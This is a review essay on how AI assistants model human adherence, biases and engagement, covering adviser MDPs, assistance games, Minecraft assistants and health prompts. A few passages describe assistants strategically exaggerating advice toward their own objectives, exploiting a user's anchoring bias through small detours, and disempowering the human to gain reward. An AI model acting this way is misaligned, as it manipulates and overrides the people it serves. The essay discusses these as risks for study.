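Refusing recommendations can reduce profit, but people are sometimes right to refuse. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports the experiment at a car-parts retailer in which merchants overrode 71% of a decision tool's recommendations. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, although they raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest that merchants have the greatest advantage where the tool has little sales history to learn from.

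The adherence-aware MDP cannot represent this advantage, because it assumes that the adviser has the correct model of the problem. An adviser built on this MDP would treat the merchants' good overrides as noise and plan around them.

Warehouse workers at Alibaba, a Chinese online retailer, also had information that the algorithm lacked. The algorithm chose a box for each order but did not account for items that fold or compress, so workers could sometimes use a smaller one. They also switched to larger boxes, possibly to save effort. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that these departures increased packing time overall.

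Sun and colleagues predicted which instructions workers were likely to reject and changed them in advance. In a randomised field experiment, this cut the rate of switching to larger boxes from 29.5% to 23.8% among the targeted packages and reduced their average packing time by 4.5%. The experiment is the best field evidence that allowing for refusal can improve advice. But packing one order hardly affects the next, so it does not test the adherence-aware MDP's main claim, that a first step should depend on whether people will follow the later ones.

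Some overrides have an immediate benefit but a later drawback. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a study of radiologists who reordered their work to group similar tasks, which saves them the effort of switching but may lower their long-run productivity.

### Do people refuse the right advice?

A constant $\theta$ implies that people are as likely to follow bad advice as good advice. The evidence on this is mixed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who used a risk score to screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline. The staff were less likely to follow the tool when it displayed a wrong score, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. But *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insight was more valuable, and too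 little when it was less valuable.

A constant $\theta$ overstates the danger of imperfect advisers if people can recognise bad advice, and overstates advisers' usefulness if people refuse mostly when the advice is good. A model in which $\theta$ depends on the state and the action can represent both patterns, but it still assumes that a person who rejects a recommendation chooses among the other actions in their usual proportions.

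*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports data that contradict this assumption. In the study, 228 critical care physicians treated sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in up to six difficult written cases. They chose among combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, and five experts had rated every option beforehand. In the records of 6,928 patients, the AI system had looked better than doctors' real decisions, except in several types of complex case. Its advice was often poor in the cases used in this study.

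Physicians chose the recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions when they saw a single recommendation, and in 8.0% without advice. The increase did not differ detectably between good and poor advice, so a constant $\theta$ describes this part of their behaviour fairly well. In the mixture model, the two percentages imply an adherence level of about 0.20.

The model predicts the result much less accurately. Unaided physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, and always following the advice would have given 31.8%. A mixture with $\theta = 0.20$ should therefore reach about 44%, but physicians with the advice reached 56.3%. The improvement over unaided decisions was not statistically significant, so the advice may not have helped. Still, no constant mixture of unaided decisions and the advice could exceed 47.1%.

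The plans physicians chose instead of the recommended one suggest why. Sivaraman and colleagues counted how often physicians picked a neighbouring plan, such as the recommended fluids with a dose of blood-pressure drugs one step higher or lower. In the mixture model, advice reduces the share of every plan except the recommended one by the same fraction, here about a fifth.

| Quality of the advice | Neighbouring plans, no advice | Predicted by the mixture | With advice |
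|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 48.7% | 39% | 21.3% |
| Poor | 25.5% | 20% | 38.8% |

When the advice was poor, the physicians seem to have chosen neighbouring plans more often, which a mixture cannot produce. That rise alone could be due to chance ($p = 0.09$), but the difference between the two rows is highly significant. The physicians apparently reconsidered when they saw the recommendation and then adjusted it. With poor advice, they were far more likely to choose optimally if they picked a neighbouring plan than a more distant one.

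The format of the advice mattered too. Physicians who saw a list of treatments to avoid chose an optimal treatment 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than those who saw one recommendation. Noti and Chen had also found that people accept advice more readily when it is rare. Adherence therefore depends partly on the adviser. It can also change over time. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (Pulick and Carpenter, 2026) models patients whose adherence depends on earlier recommendations and on how well they followed them.

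A more general model gives the probability of every action after every recommendation. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses such a distribution, $P(a \mid r, x)$, where $r$ is the recommendation and $x$ the context. It can represent physicians who adjust a plan as well as those who accept or reject it. The problem still reduces to an ordinary MDP as long as people's responses depend only on the current state and recommendation. But the model needs much more data, because with 12 possible treatments it has 132 free probabilities in each state, while the simplest mixture has one adherence level for all states.

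It also allows for deliberately exaggerated advice, which the simple mixture rules out. If a doctor reliably gives one step less than the recommended dose, the adviser gets the best result by recommending one step more than the best dose. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) studies advisers that shape their recommendations this way to move the final decision towards their own objective when the person also consults another source. The exaggeration works only while the doctor keeps discounting it, because a doctor who began to trust the adviser and followed it exactly would give too much.

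## Assistants that must infer both goals and biases

An adviser that plans for partial compliance still needs to know what counts as a good result. In chess, the kitchen game and the sepsis cases, the designers could specify this. Someone planning a day out in an unfamiliar city can recognise a good trip but couldn't write down a formula for it, and they may have habits that keep them from finding a good one. The assistant has to infer both their preferences and their habits from what they do.

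### Choose, then compare

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, by Sebastiaan De Peuter and Samuel Kaski, describes an assistant that must infer a person's goals and biases while helping them. "Zero-shot" means that the assistant has no records of the person from earlier problems. The assistant only makes suggestions, and the person takes every action.

To predict how a person will respond, the assistant uses a two-step model. The person first chooses an action $a$ without help and then compares it with the suggestion $a'$. Let $\hat Q(a)$ be the value the person sees in an action, which may differ from its true value. If the person has no prior leaning towards any action, the probability of choosing $a$ in the first step is proportional to

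$$\exp\big(\beta_1 \hat Q(a)\big)$$

The person then switches to the suggestion with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\beta_2\,[\hat Q(a')-\hat Q(a)]\big)}$$

Higher values of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ mean that the person more reliably picks the option they value more. Comparing two options is easier than finding the best of many, so $\beta_2$ is larger than $\beta_1$, and in one of the experiments it is ten times as large. At $\beta_2 = 20$, the person accepts a suggestion that looks better by 0.1 about 88% of the time, and one that looks worse by 0.1 about 12% of the time. With a fixed adherence level, the person would be equally likely to accept either suggestion.

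A tourist who refuses to add a museum two kilometres from their route may dislike museums, or may resist large changes to a plan they have already made, a bias called *anchoring*. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand and predict the refusal equally well, the refusal doesn't help the assistant tell which is right. The assistant could then suggest a museum around the corner. If a tourist who likes museums but is anchored would accept this 80% of the time, and one who dislikes museums 10% of the time, acceptance raises the probability of anchoring from 50% to 89%.

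The assistant does the same calculation for every combination of a possible goal $\omega$ and possible biases $\eta$. After each response, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

$$\Pr(\omega,\eta \mid a) \;\propto\; \Pr(\omega,\eta)\;\hat\pi(a \mid s,a';\omega,\eta)$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the probability that the two-step model gives to the action the person took.

To choose a suggestion, the assistant searches a tree whose branches are suggestions and responses. Each simulation draws one possible person from the assistant's current beliefs, tries suggestions on that person, and adds up the reward according to that person's goal. The assistant averages over hundreds of thousands of simulations. This took about ten hours of processor time for one simulated day trip.

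The search automatically favours informative suggestions. Simulated tourists who accept the nearby museum share a branch, and most of them are anchored museum-lovers, so the search finds a follow-up that suits them. It finds a different follow-up for those who refuse. A suggestion that separates the two groups scores higher because the next suggestion can suit each group better. For day trips, the search looked only two suggestions ahead, so its scores did not include the benefit of information that would become useful only after that.

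### Trips and stockrooms

In the first simulation, a tourist chooses among 100 places to visit in a 12-hour day. The value of a trip depends on the tourist's interest in 20 topics and on how much they are willing to pay for admission. About half of the simulated tourists were anchored and refused to consider any place more than 500 metres from their current route. De Peuter and Kaski ran the simulation 75 times, with new places and a new tourist each time.

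The study compared advice with automation, in which the assistant learns what the tourist wants and then plans the trip itself. One automated assistant learned by watching the tourist plan, and another learned by asking which of two trips they preferred. A third handed control back to the tourist when it was too uncertain. Advice was slow at first because the tourist had to make every change, but it produced significantly better trips than all three from the 18th interaction. A hybrid that could either give advice or change the plan directly was ahead from the eighth.

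In the second simulation, a shopkeeper decides how much of three products to make in each of 50 periods. Unsold goods cost money to store, and shortages drive customers away. The shopkeeper plans with a single guess of future demand, which is too high if the shopkeeper is an optimist and too low if the shopkeeper is a pessimist. The table gives the average total reward over 20 runs.

| Help | Total reward |
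|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Automation that can hand control back | 163.1 |
| Learning the reward, then automating | 165.6 |
| Advice or direct action | 175.0 |
| Advice only | 185.5 |
| Automation with the true reward known | 187.6 |

Advice gave 97% of the improvement that automation achieved when it had the true reward, but it required the shopkeeper to make a decision in every period. Automating from the start, using the assistant's initial assumptions, was better for someone who wanted to make only a few decisions.

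### Why advice tolerates wrong guesses

Advice led to slightly better estimates of the tourists' goals than automation did, but De Peuter and Kaski consider the difference too small to explain the better trips. Their main explanation is that the person usually rejects a bad suggestion, whereas nobody stops a bad automatic change.

Suppose that a change the assistant favours is equally likely to improve the result by 0.1 or worsen it by 0.1. Making the change automatically gains nothing on average. If the assistant suggests the change instead, and the person accepts good suggestions 88% of the time and bad ones 12% of the time, the average gain is 0.038, because the person usually rejects the change when it would worsen the result.

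The assistant needed this protection in the trip experiment because it considered only 1,024 combinations of goals and biases. The 20 topics alone allow more than a million combinations of interests, so the right answer was usually missing and the assistant could become confident in a wrong one.

However, the simulated people were good at recognising bad advice because De Peuter and Kaski designed them that way. The physicians in the sepsis study followed good and poor recommendations to about the same extent. If people accept advice regardless of its quality, the expected gain in the example is again zero, and advice is no safer than automation. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that some biases could make people follow bad advice. They did not test the assistant on people who reason differently from the two-step model.

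Giving advice at all helped more than inferring the bias instead of assuming one. In the trip experiment, the assistant could tell with 95% accuracy after two interactions whether the tourist was anchored. Versions that assumed every tourist was anchored, or that none was, did significantly worse after 11 interactions. Before that, the assumption made little difference because the most attractive suggestions were nearby anyway. In the shop, the total reward was 175.5 when the assistant assumed no bias, 179.9 when it assumed optimism and 173.3 when it assumed pessimism. Even the worst of these assumptions kept about 80% of the benefit of advice.

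### Building a house without seeing the plan

Advice leaves all the actions to the person. In an *assistance game*, the assistant acts too. A human and an assistant share an environment and receive the same reward, but the reward depends on a goal $\omega$ that only the human can see. If the human takes action $a^H_t$ and the assistant takes action $a^R_t$ at step $t$, their joint result is

$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1} R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\omega)\Big]$$

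where $\pi_R$ is the assistant's policy. For a fixed human policy, the best assistant is the one that maximises $J$. It has no reason to deceive or flatter the human, because its reward depends on the real goal and not on approval. It may also do better by waiting for more evidence than by acting on a guess. The *MindZero* team describes the trade-off in a simpler building task: *MindZero* (2026) notes that late guesses limit the help an assistant can give, while early wrong guesses can be very costly.

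Assistance games are hard to solve. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study games that the human and the assistant play repeatedly. They give efficient algorithms that guarantee, in the long run, about 63% of the reward that the best joint plan would earn, and prove that guaranteeing more is computationally intractable. The guarantee requires both the human and the assistant to follow the prescribed algorithms, which real people won't do. The intractability result concerns the worst case, so typical games may be much easier.

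Earlier researchers had mostly studied assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied one with more than $10^{400}$. A person builds a house from blocks in a version of the video game Minecraft, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1 point.

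A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. If the assistant places a block that is right with probability $p$, it earns $2p-1$ on average, which is negative when $p$ is below one half. Early in training, nearly all its guesses are wrong, so it learns to do almost nothing. The reward also depends on the human's moves, which makes it hard to tell which of the assistant's actions helped.

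Laidlaw and colleagues therefore separated guessing the plan from deciding what to build. Their program extends AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. The network has four outputs: promising actions for the assistant, the expected future reward, the likely type of block at each location in the finished house, and the human's likely next action. The search tries an action for the assistant and draws a human action from the network's prediction. It then estimates the reward by averaging over the possible plans:

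$$\hat R = \sum_{\omega} R(s,a^H,a^R;\omega)\,\hat p(\omega \mid h')$$

Here $h'$ is the history including the new pair of actions, because the human's move is evidence about the plan. The search then continues from the resulting position. After each batch of games, training adjusts the network to match the search's choices, the rewards earned, the true plans and the human's actions.

With a simulated partner, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the partner's building actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search after training, so its advantage over the standard method doesn't come from extra computation during the game.

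### A believable partner to practise with

The assistant trained entirely with simulated humans, so its training depended on how they behaved. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of a human builder. Two used reinforcement learning to build as well as possible. Three used behavioural cloning, based on 18 recorded sessions by five people, with a human assistant present in half of the sessions. The other three combined cloning with search, a method that Jacob and colleagues had also used to model strong chess players.

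The table shows the most accurate model of each kind. Prediction error is the cross-entropy on the moves of people building alone. It is lower when the model gives higher probability to the moves they made.

| Human model | Prediction error | House built after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Cloning | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Cloning with search | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
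| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The near-optimal builder predicted people's moves badly and worked much too fast. The clone predicted single moves best but worked far too slowly, because its small errors accumulated. Adding search to the clone made its single predictions slightly worse but brought its pace close to people's. Chess clones had shown the same weakness, and search helped there too.

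Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant with all eight simulated builders. Assistants trained with searching clones generally did best, and those trained with near-optimal builders did worst. Training with a near-optimal builder resembles naive advice, since the assistant learns to help someone who makes few mistakes. The comparison therefore supports modelling the person, although real people tested only the assistant trained with the combined model.

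Sixteen people took part in that test. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They rated helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 5, giving the new assistant 3.1, the imitator 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the new assistant than alone.

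Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the others. However, the imitator is a weak comparison because Laidlaw and colleagues had only nine sessions of a human helper to train it on. The study shows that the method can help real people, but not that it would beat an imitator trained on plenty of data.

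The assistant also did not have to separate goals from errors itself, because the experimenters assigned each participant a house, displayed it as a transparent blueprint, and supplied the true plans during training. Nobody can supply the true plan for a tourist who has never described the trip they want.

### When a goal looks like a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour does not reveal what they want. They divide a person into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An explanation of the person fits if

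$$p(R) = \pi_H$$

An observer who knows the human's policy $\pi_H$ exactly still cannot determine the reward from it alone, because for any reward, some planner produces $\pi_H$. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi_H$.

In the two-move example, a player who always picks B may want to play B and be choosing perfectly. They may instead want to avoid B and fail every time, or want nothing and play B out of habit. All three explanations fit the player's choices equally well, even though the last two sound absurd.

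Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't help to infer what a person wants from their behaviour. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Given a description of the behaviour, it takes only a few more lines to add "and this is exactly what the person wants". A sensible explanation is longer because it must also specify which behaviour is a mistake and how large each bias is. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation of about the same length as the original, in which the person wants the opposite of what we thought. They argue only informally that sensible explanations are longer, but they prove the result about reversal for any reasonable programming language.

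An assistant therefore needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and it cannot learn these from observation. People routinely judge each other's wishes and errors and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share such assumptions.

De Peuter and Kaski built their assistant to assume that people tend to choose what they value, which rules out the reversed explanation, and to consider only a few kinds of goals and biases. Its 95% accuracy in detecting anchoring therefore means that it can choose between two possibilities its designers specified.

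Some people will not fit any of the user models the assistant considers. For example, a tourist with a bad knee might refuse distant places because walking hurts. The reward in the trip experiment includes interests and prices but no dislike of walking, so the assistant could explain the refusals only as anchoring or a lack of interest. If it inferred anchoring, the hybrid version might add a place across town to overcome the supposed bias. More observations would not correct this, because the true explanation would still be missing from the assistant's models.

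Confusing a person's goals with their biases matters only when the two explanations require different help. For example, an assistant that is about to leave should suggest B both to a player who cannot find the follow-up to A and to one who doesn't want what A leads to. An assistant can also offer help that doesn't depend on knowing the goal.

Even an observer who assumes the right goal may be unable to detect a bias. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a person who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and wants as many successes as possible. A person with a fixed bias recognises a real success with probability $u$ and mistakes a failure for a success with probability $v$. An option with a true success rate of $\mu$ then appears to have the rate

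$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu)$$

Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal 80% of the time, and a diner fails to appreciate half of the good meals but never enjoys a bad one. This diner enjoys 40% of the meals, so their choices follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased diner whose restaurants serve good meals only 40% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices can't do better than chance at telling the two diners apart. Observing the meals as well can help, and in simulations, an observer that also saw the outcomes learned which type of person it was watching.

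### Ways to narrow it down

Researchers can make the problem easier by adding assumptions or evidence. Biechy and colleagues propose intervening to detect confirmation bias, which leads a person to discount bad results from an option they already believe in. If the observer makes that option fail repeatedly, an unbiased person gives up on it while a biased one continues. In simulations, separating the two types well took 16 forced rounds, compared with 27 when the person chose freely. However, the test can fail for a fixed bias like the diner's. It would also be intolerable in practice, and Biechy and colleagues say fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. Suggesting a museum around the corner is a much gentler intervention that can also separate explanations.

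A second approach is to model how mistakes arise. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) consider a user who plans well but forgets. In their simulated maze, the user must look at an object in one room and then walk to the matching exit. At each step, each memory of the object disappears with a fixed probability. A user with perfect memory looks once and leaves. At a forgetting rate of 40%, the user looks for longer, and at 70% they sometimes walk back to check. If the user forgets immediately, they guess the exit without looking.

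In the model, someone who walks back from the exit may be checking something rather than changing their mind. The assistant simulates possible memories for each forgetting rate and gives more weight to the rates that best predict the user's moves. This reduced the initial error in the estimated rate by 90% within 45 steps.

The assistant then used this estimate to choose how to help. It could do nothing, remind the user of the object for a small penalty, or recommend a move for a larger one. It learned to leave users with good memories mostly alone and to remind moderately forgetful users shortly before they had to choose an exit. It more often recommended a move to users who forgot almost immediately, since they would forget a reminder before they could use it.

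Zhu and colleagues could identify the bias from observation alone because the assistant already knew the maze, the goal and how memory fails. The observer of the two diners, by contrast, does not know the restaurants' success rates. Zhu and colleagues' result therefore doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. It also comes only from simulated users whose forgetting exactly matches the assistant's model.

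Even with such knowledge, the most important biases may be the hardest to detect. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) reports that, in a simple driving simulation, a tendency to ignore traffic cones was easier to identify than a tendency to ignore parked cars. In this model, drivers pay attention to whatever matters most for their plans. This can outweigh a tendency to ignore parked cars, so the more dangerous bias is less visible in ordinary driving.

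### A person who wants to be understood

People can also make their goals easier to infer by choosing informative actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, call this choice *pedagogic*. They study a robot that interprets each action as a deliberate signal, and call this interpretation *pragmatic*.

In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and must add two more. One possible shape needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top, added in either order. The person places a block at the side, and the robot must decide what to do next.

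An ordinary robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone. Someone who wants the first shape must place the block at the side, while someone who wants the second would do so half the time. If the robot's initial belief in the first shape was $b$, it becomes

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac12(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

This is below one half whenever $b$ is below one third. The robot then places its block on top, which completes the wrong shape if the person wanted the first one. The person wouldn't have done better by placing a block on top instead, so no available move could have corrected the robot.

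A pragmatic robot considers what else the person could have done. Someone who wanted the second shape could have placed a block on top and ruled out the first shape without losing any reward. The robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean the first shape, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible result in games where the person can signal every goal clearly without losing any reward.

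The proof assumes a nearly perfectly rational person. Suppose instead that people never think about signalling, and that 20% of them want the first shape, matching the robot's initial belief of $b = 0.2$. The ordinary robot completes the right shape only for the 80% who want the second one. The pragmatic robot completes the right shape for everyone who wants the first but only half of those who want the second, or 60% of people overall. It does better on average than the ordinary robot only if more than half of people signal.

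Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge the concern that pragmatic robots depend on people intending to signal. They reply that such a robot at least gives the person a way to control the outcome. This is an advantage for people who know about it, but the study includes no experiment with people, so we don't know how many would discover the convention.

### How an accurate model could be misused

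De Peuter and Kaski warn that an assistant with a highly accurate model of a person could weaken that person's control, for example by exploiting their biases. Their own method could be misused this way, because its model predicts the person's response to every possible suggestion and its search finds the suggestions that lead to the highest reward. If someone replaced the tourist's reward with a museum's ticket sales, the same search would look for the suggestions most likely to sell tickets. It might lead an anchored tourist to a distant museum through a series of small detours, each short enough to accept.

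An assistant can cause harm that its designer did not intend. While trying to make the standard learning method work in Minecraft, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own building. They point out that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might benefit from stopping the human from acting so that it could do the work itself.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an assistant may be manipulating a person if it pushes them into situations where they act far from optimally by their own standards. In the notation used here, these are states where $V^*(s) - V^H(s)$ is large. For the two-move player with $p = 0.5$, the gap is 0.5 after move A and zero after move B. By this measure, even naive, well-meant advice to play A could look like manipulation, so the assistant's purpose presumably also matters.

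Measuring the gap also requires knowing what the person wants. Suggesting a place across town may free the tourist from a habit they would be glad to lose if they are anchored, but it makes their day worse if they have a bad knee. Unless the assistant can distinguish these cases, it may override the tourist's wishes while trying to correct a bias.

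## People who give up, tune out or adapt in response to help

An assistant that tries to correct a bias may also change how the person acts afterwards. Most of the models so far leave this out by assuming that the person has a fixed policy $\pi_H$, or follows advice with a probability that earlier advice doesn't affect. But patients quit exercise programmes, drivers start ignoring warnings, and someone steering a robot may adopt the robot's plan. A designer can account for this by expanding the state to include the person's patience, engagement or willingness to adapt, so that the model covers how each act of help affects the person as well as the task.

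### Effort now, reward later

Naive advice is of little use to people who already know what they should do. A patient with an injured shoulder may know that the exercises work, but the exercises are unpleasant now and the benefit is months away. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) models such a patient as moving along a chain of states that ends in recovery. Doing the exercises takes effort and may move the patient one state forward. Skipping them may move the patient back, or into a separate state, disengagement, which the patient cannot leave.

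The patient plans perfectly but with a low discount factor $\gamma$, so distant rewards count for little. The assistant can raise $\gamma$, for example by guiding the patient to imagine a future event as if it were happening now. It can also make the effort feel lighter, perhaps by awarding a badge. Both effects last only one step.

Let $r_g$ be the reward for recovery, $r_b$ the (negative) reward for a session of exercise, and $p_g$ the chance that a session brings progress. With $k$ states to go, working steadily towards the goal is worth

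$$r_g\,q^k + r_b\,\frac{1-q^k}{1-\gamma}, \qquad q = \frac{\gamma p_g}{1-\gamma(1-p_g)}$$

The first term is the discounted value of the goal and the second is the accumulated effort. Suppose recovery is worth 10, each session takes an effort of 1 and always brings progress, and giving up is worth 0.

| Sessions still needed | Value of working, $\gamma = 0.5$ | Value of working, $\gamma = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
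| 1 | 4.00 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 4.60 |
| 3 | −0.50 | 2.68 |
| 4 | −1.25 | 1.14 |
| 5 | −1.63 | −0.08 |

A patient with $\gamma = 0.5$ needs no help to do the last two sessions. With three or four sessions left, raising $\gamma$ to 0.8 makes them patient enough to continue instead of giving up. With five left, they would give up even at $\gamma = 0.8$, so the intervention is wasted.

Nofshin and colleagues prove that the best policy is always for the assistant to do nothing while the person is far from the goal, intervene in a middle range, and do nothing again once the person will continue alone. The range depends heavily on the person. In one of their examples, a very short-sighted patient who finds the exercises highly unpleasant can be helped only in the last state before the goal. An equally short-sighted patient who minds the exercises less needs no help in that state but can be helped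 in all the others.

The penalty for intervening can narrow the range further. The patient in the table needs two interventions when four sessions away but only one when three away. If the penalty for each intervention is more than half the reward for a recovery, the assistant should help only at three sessions away. Nofshin and colleagues describe such an assistant as waiting until the person is closer to the goal. But in their model people make progress only by doing the exercises, so someone who has stopped farther away never gets closer and the assistant never helps them.

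### When the model of the patient is wrong

The assistant doesn't need an accurate model of the person as long as it finds the right range. Nofshin and colleagues prove that a chain can replace a more complicated model of a person whenever the best help for that person has the same three regions. This covers some people with several separate reasons for dropping out. It also covers people on whom an intervention backfires, and the assistant can treat that intervention as having no effect.

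They also simulated people who break the model's assumptions, with 200 in each test, excluding those who could not reach the goal even with ideal help. For four of the 12 tests, the table compares the assistant's average reward in the sixth episode with that of the best of five simpler methods. Higher (less negative) rewards are better.

| What the model gets wrong | Chain model, mild error | Best alternative, mild error | Chain model, severe error | Best alternative, severe error |
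|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor fluctuates | −7.8 | −15.8 | −20.7 | −21.2 |
| Person chooses imperfectly | −7.2 | −16.0 | −24.3 | −23.4 |
| Burden fluctuates | −14.5 | −14.4 | −36.0 | −33.4 |
| Distance to the goal is wrong | −21.2 | −15.6 | −35.8 | −24.5 |

With mild errors, the chain model had the better average in ten of the 12 tests (Nofshin and colleagues count nine). With severe errors, it was ahead in seven, sometimes by very little. It failed most clearly when progress was measured wrongly, which makes sense because the method depends on knowing how far the person has progressed. Every method, including the ideal one, did worse when burden fluctuated, so asking users about pain or mood might improve an exercise app more than a better planner would.

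These results all come from simulation, and Nofshin and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. They also assume that the effects of interventions wear off immediately, which excludes habituation, in which a repeated prompt gradually stops working.

### Prompts that use up goodwill

Pulick and Carpenter drop that assumption. In their model, a patient has an engagement level $x_t$, and a higher level makes compliance more likely. For a single type of prompt, the level changes from day to day as

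$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b + c\,d_t + w_t$$

where $d_t$ is 1 if the patient complies and 0 otherwise, $a$ is how much engagement carries over, $b$ is the effect of being prompted, $c$ is the effect of complying, and $w_t$ is random variation. If the patient complies with probability $p$, the prompt changes the next day's engagement by $b + cp$ on average. With $b = -0.5$ and $c = 0.8$, this is positive only when $p$ is above 0.625. A prompt the patient will probably ignore then makes the next one easier to ignore too.

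The signs of the effects in this example match those from fitting the model to a trial in which 16 office workers received random prompts to stand up or take a short walk. Prompts, especially those to walk, seemed to lower engagement, and complying seemed to raise it. With so few workers, the estimates are very uncertain.

Pulick and Carpenter then generated 100 simulated patients from the fitted model. In some settings, an assistant that ignored future engagement did well enough for up to about half of them, because one recommendation was nearly always best. Others gained a lot from an assistant that planned ahead. On average, over the half of patients for whom each method did worst, the planner's loss was 13% of the loss from random recommendations, compared with 37% for the next-best method. But the simulated patients behaved exactly as the planner assumed, and the planner could observe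 their engagement, which the trial had not recorded. The simulations also included a motivating message whose strength the researchers chose themselves.

### Advice that the person didn't need

Good advice can also wear people out if they would have made the right decision anyway. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, give the example of a car that warns its driver of collisions every time they park in their own garage. In their model, the adherence level $\theta$ changes with experience:

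$$\theta_{t+1} = \begin{cases} (1-\eta)\,\theta_t & \text{after redundant advice} \\ \theta_t + \eta\,(1-\theta_t) & \text{after useful advice, or after any mistake} \\ \theta_t & \text{after a correct decision without advice} \end{cases}$$

The advice is always correct. It is redundant if the person would have been right without it, and useful if it prevents a mistake. The parameter $\eta$ sets how fast engagement changes.

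Suppose that the person would be right alone with probability $c$ and receives advice every time. The expected change in engagement is then

$$\eta\,\big[(1-c)-\theta_t\big]$$

so engagement drifts towards $1-c$, the share of decisions the person would get wrong alone. This is reasonable in a stable situation, since people end up listening about as often as they need to. The trouble comes when the situation changes. With $\eta = 0.3$, five redundant warnings in a row reduce a fully engaged driver's adherence to 0.17. If the driver then enters an unfamiliar car park, they will probably ignore the first warning that matters.

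Steyvers and Mayer illustrate this with a simulated run of 100 decisions that alternates between familiar and unfamiliar situations every 20 steps. The simulated person is always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. The person made 85% of the decisions correctly with advice at every step and 77% without any advice. When a planner that took the person's engagement into account stayed silent in familiar situations, the person made 91% correctly.

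The advantage was smaller when the situation had a 10% chance of changing at random at each step. The table shows part of the parameter sweep, which uses this chance by default.

| Change from the default | Timed advice | Constant advice | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 83.6% | 65.1% |
| Engagement changes slowly ($\eta = 0.1$) | 87.0% | 80.9% | 65.1% |
| Right 70% of the time in unfamiliar situations | 89.4% | 88.9% | 85.0% |
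| Right 80% of the time in familiar situations | 78.2% | 78.2% | 55.1% |
| Right 70% of the time in familiar situations | 76.8% | 76.8% | 50.1% |
| Situation changes with 50% probability | 77.1% | 76.9% | 65.3% |

Constant advice works as well as planned advice when the person makes a fair number of mistakes even in familiar situations, because the planner then chooses to advise every time. It works nearly as well when the situation changes half the time. The figures are consistent with an assistant that must decide whether to advise before it knows the next situation, and at that rate of change the previous situation gives no clue. Choosing when to advise therefore helps when the assistant can predict where the person is reliable and where they are not.

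Under this rule, someone who is always wrong in unfamiliar situations does better with timed advice (92.8%) than someone who is right 30% of the time (86.6%), because the first person never finds the advice redundant in those situations and so keeps listening.

### Silence tested on people

Steyvers and Mayer have no behavioural data yet. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test, a preregistered experiment with 455 people. Each participant made eight personal finance decisions, making each one alone before getting a chance to revise it. One group received advice on every decision. The other group knew that the assistant would advise selectively, and received no advice on two of the first six decisions. The experiment compares the groups on the last two decisions, when both received advice.

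| How people rated their own financial skill | Accepted after constant advice | Accepted after selective advice |
|---|---|---|
| High (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Lower (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

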